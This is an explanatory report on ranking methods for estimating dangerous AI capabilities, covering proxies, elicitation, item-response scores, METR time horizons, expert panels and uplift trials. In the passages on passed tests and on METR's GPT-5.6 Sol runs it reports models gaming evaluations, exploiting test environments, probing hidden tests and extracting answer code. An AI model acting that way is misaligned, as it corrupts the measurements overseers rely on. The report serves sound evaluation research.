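# Ranking methods for estimating dangerous AI capabilities when the true level is never observed

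## What is being estimated and why it is never observed

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could enable severe harm, such as carrying out a network attack or helping a novice make a pathogen. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers try to estimate how strong these abilities are in a given system, because decisions about releasing it or restricting access depend on the answer. Their methods include test batteries, statistical models and expert panels. Two methods can give very different estimates for the same system, and there is no known true value to check them against.

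The target is the true level of a dangerous capability, and an estimation method is any fixed procedure that turns evidence about a system into an estimate of the target. Because the target is never observed, it is hard to tell which method deserves trust. An engineer who doubts a thermometer can compare it with an accurate one, but dangerous capabilities have no accurate instrument to serve as the standard. The problem is to rank estimation methods without observing the target.

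*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, describes how a dangerous capability evaluation usually works. Evaluators set a capability threshold, the level at which access to the system would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with the tools they already have. They choose safe, measurable proxy tasks to stand in for the harmful one and score the system on them. They also work on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, computing budget and extra training to bring out the system's best performance.

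Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks for AI systems to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from April 2026 on a 32-step attack against a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In this example, the target is something like the ability to take over a real company's network. The simulation is the proxy task, and the elicitation includes a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

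*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which people with minimal laboratory experience attempted five laboratory tasks. The tasks model a reverse-genetics workflow, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Some participants had help from large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and the others did not. The difference in performance between the groups is the uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. The tasks are again a proxy, this time for how much such a system would help a novice produce something dangerous.

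In both cases researchers infer a quantity they cannot measure from several they can. Statisticians call the inferred quantity a latent variable. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts it with a person's height, which anyone can measure directly. It also describes the usual assumption in the social sciences that no collection of tests captures such a quantity completely or without error. Several tests of the same capability should share some signal, and each adds its own errors.

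### Four reasons the true level stays hidden

**Evaluators cannot run the harmful task itself.** No one will ask amateurs to build a bioweapon with a chatbot's help and count how many succeed. Shah and colleagues note that evaluators instead use proxies, such as multiple-choice questions about synthesising a pathogen. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that even the most realistic simulations rely on proxies for legal and safety reasons. It adds that careful trials give participants a laboratory, materials and a clearly stated goal, which a real attacker would have to find alone. This makes the proxy easier than the real task. A proxy can also understate the danger. If experts decide that thinking up novel biological threats is the hard part, a system that fails a test of that skill may still help an attacker in ways that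 nobody tested. Evaluators therefore don't know how far a proxy result is from the true capability or, in many cases, whether it is too high or too low.

**A capability is a maximum.** Write *s*(*e*) for a model's success rate on some task under elicitation *e*, that is, under one particular combination of prompt, tools, budget and training. The model's capability on that task is then

*c* = the maximum of *s*(*e*) over every *e* in *E*,

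where *E* contains all the ways in which anyone might set the model up. Evaluators try a handful of these and keep the best result, which can equal *c* or fall short of it. They cannot work through the whole of *E*, if only because it includes techniques that no one has invented yet.

The shortfall can be large. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an early example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of memory error on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark (a standardized test) of finding and exploiting software flaws. Another team then wrote new scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With it, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

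Computing budget has a similar effect on newer systems. AISI found that each doubling of the tokens used per attempt raises the success rate on its cyber tasks by about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found no plateau within the budgets it covered. AISI has also pointed out that a single reported score doesn't show how much computing the evaluators allowed.

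One could limit *E* to set-ups within a plausible attacker's means, which is roughly how Shah and colleagues define elicitation. This makes the maximum more manageable, but evaluators must then guess the attacker's skill and budget. Barnett and Thiergart observe that this information is classified for state attackers. Shah and colleagues leave open how much elicitation effort is right.

**Convention partly determines what counts as a capability.** In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". To apply this, someone must choose the test cases and decide what counts as success. For example, to test whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries, one examiner might show him vases and another might ask him to list the features that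 give a forgery away, and no fact about Kevin determines which test is right.

AI testing allows the same freedom. AISI estimates time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* requires 80% reliability and caps the budget at 2.5 million tokens per task, which gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do but keeps it so that results stay comparable over time. Requiring only 50% reliability would give the same model a longer horizon. Even the apparent pace of progress depends on such choices. The Decoder reports that in a later AISI analysis, horizons doubled every 40 to 50 days with a budget of 50 million tokens and every 67 to 91 days with a smaller budget.

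*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) distinguishes the construct (say, skill at software development) from the estimand, the quantity that a method estimates (say, the 50% time horizon on one set of tasks). A method can estimate the estimand accurately and still be a poor guide to the construct. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), inferring the construct from the estimand requires a theory of what the capability is and how it shows itself in measurable behaviour. Thresholds are also imprecise. If the threshold is that a system can "meaningfully" help an amateur build a bioweapon, someone has to decide how much help is meaningful and which weapons count. Two methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong, because they may be estimating different things.

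**The harm is rare or delayed.** Shah and colleagues point out that developers cannot wait to observe severe harms before deciding what to do about them. Waiting would yield ambiguous evidence anyway. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) notes that risk depends on matters outside the AI system, such as the tools that future models will offer it and how resilient society will be. A year without an attack could mean that a system is harmless, or that it is dangerous but nobody with bad intentions managed to reach it. Evaluators may also lack the time to build up a long record of predictions and outcomes. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Declare and Justify* that few generations of models may pass before dangerous ones arrive.

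Removing one of these obstacles would not remove the others. If a government permitted a full attack on a live, defended network and the model failed, the model might still have succeeded with better tools.

### What a pass proves and what a fail leaves open

A model's capability is the best it can do under any set-up, so a pass is stronger evidence than a fail. If a model completes a task under one set-up, that result is a lower bound on its capability, even if it fails under all the others. If it fails under every set-up tried, it may lack the ability, or its evaluators may not have found the set-up that works.

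More attempts with the same set-up do not solve this problem. Suppose a model fails a task in all 10 attempts. If its true success rate under that set-up were 26%, ten straight failures would happen about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 26%. A thousand attempts could push that bound much lower, but it would still apply only to the one set-up *e* they tested, and the maximum over *E* could be anything up to 100%.

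In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed "Cooling Tower", AISI's second simulated network, which involves an attack on industrial equipment. AISI declined to conclude that Mythos Preview was bad at industrial attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections of the network. In the next round of tests, a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model) finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The change may reflect further training, so it does not prove that the April version already had the ability.

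A passed test sets a lower bound on capability only if the pass is genuine. AISI reports that every model it has tested for cheating tried to cheat, for example by exploiting the test environment instead of solving the task. The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems to which someone had already given it access, and left open whether it could attack well-defended ones.

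The inference from proxy to target needs different assumptions in each direction. To infer from a pass on the proxy that a model can do the harmful task, evaluators must show that the proxy is at least as demanding. To infer from a fail that it cannot, they must show that the task requires the skill that the proxy tests and that their elicitation was adequate. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state and justify the assumptions behind the inference from a fail, since an unforeseen route to the harmful goal would invalidate it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating all results as lower bounds and keeping a safety margin above them. Barnett and Thiergart think testing cannot supply upper bounds within the current approach, but Open Philanthropy made upper bounds "within available budgets" a goal of the research it wanted to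 fund.

### What makes one method better than another

In an invented example, three methods rate the cyber capability of the same AI models on a common scale from 0 to 10. Method A rates a model by the hardest test it has passed. Method B fits a score to the model's results on many benchmarks. Method C averages the judgements of an expert panel. For one model, A gives 4, B gives 7 and C gives 8.

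A is closest if the true level is 5, but if it is 8, the panel is exactly right and A is off by half the true value. The three numbers are consistent with either level.

A method can be good in one respect and poor in another. Bias is a method's average error, so a method that tends to estimate too low has negative bias. Variance measures how much its estimates scatter when someone repeats it with a fresh panel or a new round of test runs. The mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. A method that always estimates 1 too low has a mean squared error of 1. An unbiased method whose estimates have a standard deviation of 2 has a mean squared error of 4, so the biased method is more accurate by this measure.

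Evaluators can estimate variance without knowing the true level, because they can repeat the method and measure the spread of the results. AISI does something similar when it draws 1,000 resamples of its tasks and runs to put error bands on its time horizons. Repetition does not reveal bias, because if every repetition uses the same weak elicitation, the results will agree closely and all be too low.

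Some decisions don't require an accurate estimate. Choosing which of two models to examine first requires only their correct order, which a method that underestimates every model by 1 still gets right. Applying a threshold requires only knowing which side of it the model falls on. Suppose again that the true level is 5. With a threshold of 4.5, method A's estimate of 4 misses a dangerous model, while B and C classify it correctly. With a threshold of 6, A is correct and the other two raise a false alarm. With a threshold of 3 or 9, all three methods are correct, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

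Choosing among these standards means choosing a loss function, a rule that assigns a penalty to each size and direction of error. Suppose the errors in the example are the same for every model, so that A always underestimates by 1, B always overestimates by 2 and C by 3.

| Method | Error | Squared error | Squared error if underestimates cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hardest test passed | −1 | 1 | 10 |
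| B: score fitted to benchmarks | +2 | 4 | 4 |
| C: expert panel | +3 | 9 | 9 |

On plain squared error A wins, with 1 against 4 for B. If an underestimate costs ten times as much as an overestimate of the same size, B wins with 4 against 10, and A drops to last place. The lead passes from A to B once the factor exceeds 4. If the loss grows in proportion to the error instead of its square, a factor above 2 is enough. (Anyone who knew that A always read 1 low would simply add 1 and have a perfect method, but to know that they would need the target.)

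The factor of ten is invented, but there is some support for giving underestimates more weight. The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers may prefer to send too many models for further assessment, since missing a harmful capability has greater consequences than running extra tests. Overestimates also do harm, because the security measures that protect a dangerous model are often costly and get in the way of beneficial uses, as Shah and colleagues note. A company deciding whether to test for another week loses little if the estimate was too high, while a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot take them back if the estimate was too low. The two companies could reasonably weigh errors differently, and so rank the same three methods differently on the same evidence.

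## The competing methods and how each one errs

The invented methods A, B and C have real counterparts, and evaluators use at least two other methods. These methods start from different evidence and give answers in different units, so evaluators can't directly subtract one estimate from another. But each estimate implies something people can observe, and those observations can help rank the methods.

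| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Observable result it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level detected | Passes and fails on tests ordered by severity | The most severe level with a pass | Later tests confirm this level or find a higher one |
| Latent-variable score | Many models' results on many tests | One score per model | The chance that a model passes a test it has not taken |
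| Time horizon | Results on tasks with known human working times | The task length at which a model succeeds half the time | The success rate on new tasks of a given length |
| Expert panel | Benchmark results and expert judgement | A probability or yearly cost of harm | How often attacks succeed and how much damage they do |
| Uplift trial | People's performance with and without an AI system | The ratio or gap between the groups | The gap in a repeat trial or on a more realistic task |

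### The highest level detected

Method A rated a model by the hardest test it had passed. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, worked out how far such a rule falls short. They place all dangers on one scale of severity, *y*, and order the tests along it. The estimate is

ŷ = sup{*y* : *M*(*y*) = 1},

where *M*(*y*) = 1 means that a test detected danger at level *y*, and "sup" picks out the highest such level. A system whose true level is *y*ₜ fails every test above *y*ₜ. Below that, tests detect what the system can do at a rate *r*(*y*) per unit of the scale, which Bova and colleagues call the test sensitivity. The rate is high where evaluators have many good tests and zero where they have none.

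Let *F*(*y*) be the probability that the estimate comes out at *y* or lower. For the highest pass to fall in a thin slice of the scale at *y*, a test there must succeed, at rate *r*(*y*), and nothing above it may have succeeded, which has probability *F*(*y*). The density of the estimate is therefore *r*(*y*)*F*(*y*), so the logarithm of *F* grows at rate *r*(*y*). The estimate cannot exceed *y*ₜ, so *F*(*y*ₜ) = 1. Integrating down from there gives

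*F*(ŷ) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from ŷ to *y*ₜ.

If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, the chance that the estimate falls short by at least *s* is exp(−*ks*). The average shortfall is the area under that curve from 0 to the true level *y*ₜ, which is (1 − exp(−*ky*ₜ))/*k*, or about 1/*k* when the true level is high enough. The method then underestimates by about 2 points on average with *k* = 0.5, and by about half a point with *k* = 2. The paper calls this bias positive, although its formula gives a negative number. Correcting for the shortfall requires knowing *k*, but Bova and colleagues found it hard to infer the sensitivity of real evaluations and left that to future work.

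The main example has a scale from 0 to 10 and a danger threshold at 5. By the time a system reaches level 10, evaluators have missed the crossing only if every test between 5 and 10 has failed to detect it. With a sensitivity of *k* = 0.5, the chance of this is exp(−0.5 × 5) = exp(−2.5), about 8%. If nobody has the resources to build harder tests, so that the sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of a miss rises to exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4) = exp(−0.9), about 41%. For a suite with a sensitivity of 2 up to level 6 and the same gap above it, the chance is only exp(−2.4), about 9%, because the tests between 5 and 6 catch most systems. If the threshold were 8, well inside the thinly tested region, the chance of a miss would be exp(−0.2), about 82%, for both suites.

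Bova and colleagues expect real testing to look more like the case with the gap, because competition between companies leaves less time to build tests for the most capable systems. Underestimates would then grow as the systems became more dangerous.

Their formula is optimistic because it assumes that failure on a hard test is no evidence about the easier ones, when a badly chosen set-up can make a model fail every test. If there is a 20% chance that the elicitation is so poor that no test detects anything, the 8% chance of a miss becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.08, or about 26%.

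The model also leaves out false positives, an acknowledged limitation. Because the rule keeps only the highest pass, a single false pass above the system's true level makes the estimate too high. If evaluators ran 50 tests above that level, each with an independent 2% chance of a false pass, the estimate would be too high 64% of the time. Adding hard tests therefore reduces underestimation but increases the risk of overestimation. Where evaluators have ruled out cheating and faulty scoring, underestimation is the main worry.

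### Scores fitted to many benchmarks

A rule that keeps only the highest pass discards every other result, including partial progress on failed tasks, which the milestone and expert best-of-N methods try to use. Item-response models, which come from educational and psychological testing, use the whole table of passes and fails. The usual formula for the chance that a model passes an item is

*P*(pass) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

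Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If an item has *b* = 2 and *a* = 1, a model with θ = 2 passes it half the time, one with θ = 3 passes 73% of the time and one with θ = 4 passes 88% of the time. If *a* were 3, the model with θ = 3 would pass 95% of the time. Statisticians look for the values of all three that together make the observed results most probable.

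The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a current example. It treats whole benchmarks as the items and gives each model a single general score. The index can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark by using results from other models that were tested on benchmarks used for each.

The scale of such a score is arbitrary, since adding 1 to every θ and every *b* leaves all the predictions unchanged. A score therefore has no meaning as a level of danger until someone links it to an outcome. For the same reason, if weak tools lower every model's ability by the same amount, the fitted tasks look harder while the models' scores and order stay the same, and nobody can tell from the fit that all the models could do more. If evaluators elicit only one model badly, perhaps because it is new and they have not yet adapted their tools to it, its score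 will be too low compared with the others.

A single general score can also overstate or understate a specific danger. If a developer removed virology papers from a model's training data, the score would overstate how much the model could help with pathogens. It could understate the danger of a model with extra training in hacking.

Estimates are least precise for the strongest models. If a model passes every item, a higher θ always fits at least as well, and only harder items or a prior assumption can stop the estimate from growing without limit. On a test of ten items with *b* = 2 and *a* = 1, a model with θ = 6 would pass all ten 83% of the time, and a model with θ = 8 would do so 98% of the time. Ten passes therefore barely distinguish the two models, though they may differ greatly on harder tasks.

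### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty in human working time. It collects software tasks, measures or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each, and has a model attempt them. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half:

*P*(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)),

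where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. This is the item-response formula with log *h* as the ability and log *t* as the difficulty. Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, points out one difference, which is that in METR's original model the steepness varies by AI model and not by task.

If a model has a horizon of 4 hours and β is 0.7 for each doubling of task length, it should succeed on about 80% of one-hour tasks, 33% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Testing the model on new tasks can show whether those rates are right. The hours measure how long a task takes a person, and METR (2026) corrects the common belief that a horizon is how long an AI system can work independently.

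Measuring task difficulty in human time gives the scale a unit people understand, but errors in the times carry over into the capability estimate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR measured the human time for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. If the estimates for long tasks are 50% too high, horizons in that range will be too high by roughly as much.

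Having few long tasks also makes the results imprecise. Under the previous version, with 14 such tasks, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate. The larger suite reduced this to 2.3 times. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the horizons of leading models in 2025 fell between one and four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar material, perhaps unintentionally. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the larger suite was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could complete almost all of its tasks.

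Statistical choices add further uncertainty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes a mistake in the regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Horizons at 80% reliability are more sensitive to statistical choices, because two tasks that both take a person four hours can differ a lot in difficulty, and statisticians have to decide how to allow for that spread. In the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a re-analysis on LessWrong, one contributor judged that 80% horizons depend largely on prior assumptions.

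### One set of runs, three horizons

A 20% correction is small compared with the problem METR (2026) found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts both forbidden strategies and exploits of the test environment as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its interim submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

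METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, even though both come from the same model, tasks and runs. They differ because the runs don't show what the model would have achieved if it had not cheated. In ten attempts at a long task, for example, a model might succeed honestly twice, fail honestly three times and cheat five times. Counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 20%, and counting them as successes gives 70%. Discarding them gives 40%, which is right only if the model would have succeeded as often in those five runs, without cheating,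 as it did in the other five. That is doubtful, since a model may cheat mainly when it is stuck.

If METR caught all the cheating, the true rate of honest success lies between 20% and 70%. Any cheating it missed counts as success under every treatment and raises all three estimates. Discarding runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval for that treatment is so wide.

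The choice also affects how the model ranks against others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts 11.3 hours about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as robust. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

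The best way to score cheating depends partly on the ability being measured. If it is honest software work, counting cheats as failures gives a cautious lower bound. If it is hacking, a successful exploit of the test environment is evidence of skill, though it does not show that the model could have completed the task.

### Experts who translate scores into risk

Expert panels try to translate a benchmark score or time horizon directly into a chance of harm. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a pilot with Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles whose difficulty is measured by the fastest human team's time. They chose five puzzles, with times from 7 to 330 minutes. For each, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a model's help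 if that puzzle were the hardest the model could solve.

The experts received a baseline estimate from professional forecasters in another study, who gave a group without AI a 25% chance of success. They read about each puzzle, wrote down their own estimate, discussed it for five minutes in one of two groups, and revised it. Their combined estimates were 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that had mastered the whole benchmark.

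Those numbers come from only a few experts. Eleven of the twenty invited experts accepted, but two of them could not attend and two more left after the first hour. The researchers also excluded the responses of two experts who had misinterpreted the question.

Estimates for the fourth puzzle, which took the fastest team 244 minutes, show how the two groups diverged. After discussion, the three remaining members of group A gave 55%, 60% and 60%, while both remaining members of group B gave 33%. The average increase from the baseline was 33 percentage points in group A and 8 in group B. Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the group averages from 18 points to 25.

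Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messy, with many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. Murray and colleagues recognise that more puzzle results would not settle this, because the groups disagreed about what the puzzles prove. The procedure may also have pushed the estimates up, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty and some experts felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. The question also assumed that the criminals had access to the model, so the answers overstate the risk from a model whose safeguards keep criminals out.

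*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) extends the approach from one step of an attack to whole attacks. It calculates expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of success, and the damage per successful attack. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. For each factor, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. A simulation then draws values from these ranges to produce a distribution of total damage. Because the factors are multiplied, small errors in the same direction compound. Overestimating eight factors by 10% each more than doubles the total.

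Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine human experts estimated the factors for only one, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, which alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate a panel of experts, giving it five invented professional profiles, such as someone who leads practice attacks on large companies.

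On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. Because these factors are multiplied, the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Two factors that are each 70% lower, for example, reduce the total to 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the human estimate. Close agreement on probabilities is therefore weak evidence of agreement on total risk. Murray and colleagues suspect that the simulated experts underestimate total risk, but this comparison is with a human panel whose own accuracy is unknown.

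The simulated experts also made errors of logic. They sometimes predicted less help from a model that could solve a harder puzzle, even though the instructions specified that it could solve all the easier ones too. In two scenarios, the estimated risk fell when attackers gained access to current AI. The researchers blame this partly on the simulated experts' narrower ranges. For quantities, the method calculates the mean as (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* and *b* are the ends of the fitted range and *m* is the best guess. If *m* is 1 and the range runs from 0 to 20, the mean is 4. Narrowing the range to 0–3 lowers the mean to about 1.2, even with the same best guess. The human experts made mistakes too. One gave a number that was a third of the baseline, apparently by ignoring it.

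The experts' ranges also leave out variation between attacks, covering only uncertainty about the average attack. Murray and colleagues warn that this probably understates total risk when a few extreme attacks cause much of the damage. They also say that if a model predicts ten times the baseline damage and yearly loss figures show no effect, that is significant evidence that something in the model is wrong. For now, the cyber paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

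### Trials that measure uplift in people

Uplift trials replace the expert's guess about how much an AI system would help with a measurement. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend comparing three conditions: people working with ordinary resources such as search engines, the AI system working alone, and people working with the AI system. They define the uplift ratio as

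*U* = performance of people with AI / performance of people alone.

If 10% of participants succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it, *U* is 3. The AI-alone condition matters because people can make the system less effective. If the system succeeds 40% of the time by itself, an attacker who simply followed its instructions could succeed more often than the 30% used to calculate *U*.

A ratio can also exaggerate the danger. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 20% to 100% both give *U* = 5, though they mean very different things for public safety. If nobody succeeds without AI, *U* is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the system has given people an entirely new ability. In a small trial, that warning could depend on one person's result. If none of the 20 people in an unaided group succeed, the true unaided success rate could still be as high as 14% (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

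The more common error in small trials is to miss a real effect. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. Suppose 5% of people succeed unaided and the smallest worrying uplift is a fivefold rise, to 25%. The trial then needs about 77 people per group, by the standard formula at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a doubling, to 10%, takes about 715 per group. A trial with 30 people per group could easily find no significant difference even if AI had doubled the success rate. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore call for equivalence tests, in which researchers may claim safety only if the data show that the effect is within limits set in advance.

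A trial may underestimate a dangerous capability if its participants have little practice in using AI, because they will probably get less out of it than a determined attacker who has had months to learn. The well-equipped laboratory and clear instructions that trials supply bias the estimate upward.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest validating a proxy task by checking that performance on it predicts performance on similar tasks, with an *R*² above 0.25 on new data. This requirement is weak because a proxy could pass while leaving almost three quarters of the variation in performance unexplained. The check can use only safe tasks.

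Large trials take months, and companies may release several new models in that time. Vaccaro and colleagues propose fitting a regression that predicts *U* from benchmark scores, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift crosses a set limit. Most new models would then get an uplift estimate without any human participants, and an error in their benchmark scores would carry over into that estimate.

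## Predicting held-out test results

Evaluators can use an estimate of a model's hacking ability to predict its results on new hacking tests, then check those predictions without knowing the true ability. In the item-response example, a score of θ = 3 implied a 73% chance of passing a task of difficulty 2. Evaluators can give the model many such tasks and compare the share it passes with the prediction. They can then rank several methods by how close their predictions came. This ranking covers only results on proxy tasks, and the method that predicts those best may still estimate the target capability less accurately than another method.

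The predictions have to be about held-out data, meaning results that evaluators keep from a method until it has predicted them. A flexible enough method can fit any results it is given, including their errors, so a good fit to those results is weak evidence that the method is accurate. Statisticians usually withhold data by cross-validation. They divide the data into parts called folds, fit the method to all but one fold, predict the fold they left out, and repeat until they have left out each fold.

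To rank estimation methods this way, evaluators would take these steps:

1. Fix the protocol before looking at any results, including the competing methods, the data to withhold, the scoring rule and the statistical settings.
2. Turn each method's output into a prediction of something observable, such as the chance of passing a particular task.
3. Withhold one fold.
4. Refit everything on the remaining data, including task difficulties, latent scores and any rescaling of the results.
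5. Predict the withheld results and score each prediction.
6. After repeating steps 3 to 5 for every fold, compare the methods case by case on the same withheld results.

Comparing methods case by case matters because some results are hard for every method to predict. Suppose one method has errors of 1, 4 and 9 on three tasks, and another has errors of 2, 5 and 10. The difference between their averages, 4.7 and 5.7, is small compared with the spread within each set, but the first method's error is lower by exactly 1 on every task.

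Some methods' outputs are easier to turn into predictions than others. Item-response scores and time horizons come with a formula for the chance of success. The highest level detected does not, so evaluators would have to add a rule. For example, if 12 of the 40 training models rated at level 4 passed a new test at level 5, they might predict a 30% chance of passing for the next model rated at level 4. An expert panel that estimates yearly damage predicts test results only if asked to. Held-out prediction therefore works best for ranking item-response scores and time horizons. When a rule is added, held-out prediction measures the estimate and the rule together, so a good estimate can score badly because of a poor rule.

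### Scoring the predictions

When the result is a number, such as a benchmark score, the usual measure is the squared error, (predicted − observed)². When the result is a pass or a fail, the prediction is a probability *p*, and evaluators need a scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability forecast once the result is known. Two are common. With *y* = 1 for a pass and *y* = 0 for a fail,

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²,

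log score = ln *p* after a pass, or ln(1 − *p*) after a fail.

A lower Brier score is better. Log scores are zero or negative, and the closer to zero the better.

Suppose method A gives a model a 0.7 chance of passing a withheld task, method B gives it 0.4, and the model passes. The Brier scores are 0.3² = 0.09 for A and 0.6² = 0.36 for B. The log scores are ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 for A and ln 0.4 ≈ −0.92 for B. A scores better under both rules. If the model had failed, B would have scored better under both, with a Brier score of 0.16 to A's 0.49 and a log score of −0.51 to A's −1.20.

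A single result therefore says little about which method is better, but an average over many results says more. If the model really passes tasks of this kind with frequency *q*, the expected Brier score of a forecast *p* is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term is the same for every method, so it cancels when evaluators subtract one method's average from another's. This leaves the difference between the methods' squared distances from *q*, so evaluators can rank methods by their distance from the true pass rate without knowing it. If *q* is 0.6, A's expected score is 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25 and B's is 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28. A has the lower expected score whenever *q* is above 0.55.

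Under both the Brier score and the log score, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The two rules differ mainly in how they penalize confident mistakes. If one method gives a 5% chance to a success that occurs and another gives 0.1%, their Brier scores differ modestly, at 0.90 and 0.998, while their log scores are −3.0 and −6.9. The log score is therefore attractive when the main worry is a method that gives almost no chance to a dangerous ability the model turns out to have. However, one such miss can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts, and a forecast of exactly zero scores minus infinity if the event occurs.

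### What to withhold

If evaluators withhold individual test items from a benchmark, those items share their format, subject and grading with the ones that remain, so a method can predict the results well by learning the benchmark's quirks. Withholding a whole benchmark shows whether what the method learned also applies to a different kind of test.

Withholding models tests whether a method that works for existing systems also works for a new one, which evaluators need to know at every release. But the data often include closely related models from the same developer, with similar training, which make the new model's results easier to predict. Withholding the whole family removes this help, so the test is closer to predicting results for a model from an unfamiliar developer or with a new design.

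In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) show how much the first of these choices matters. They had a language model rate each test question from 0 to 5 and above on 18 scales of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science. They added a nineteenth number for how hard the answer was to guess. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) used those 19 numbers to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the question. One used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of words, and the other was a version of Meta's LLaMA model with extra training for the task.

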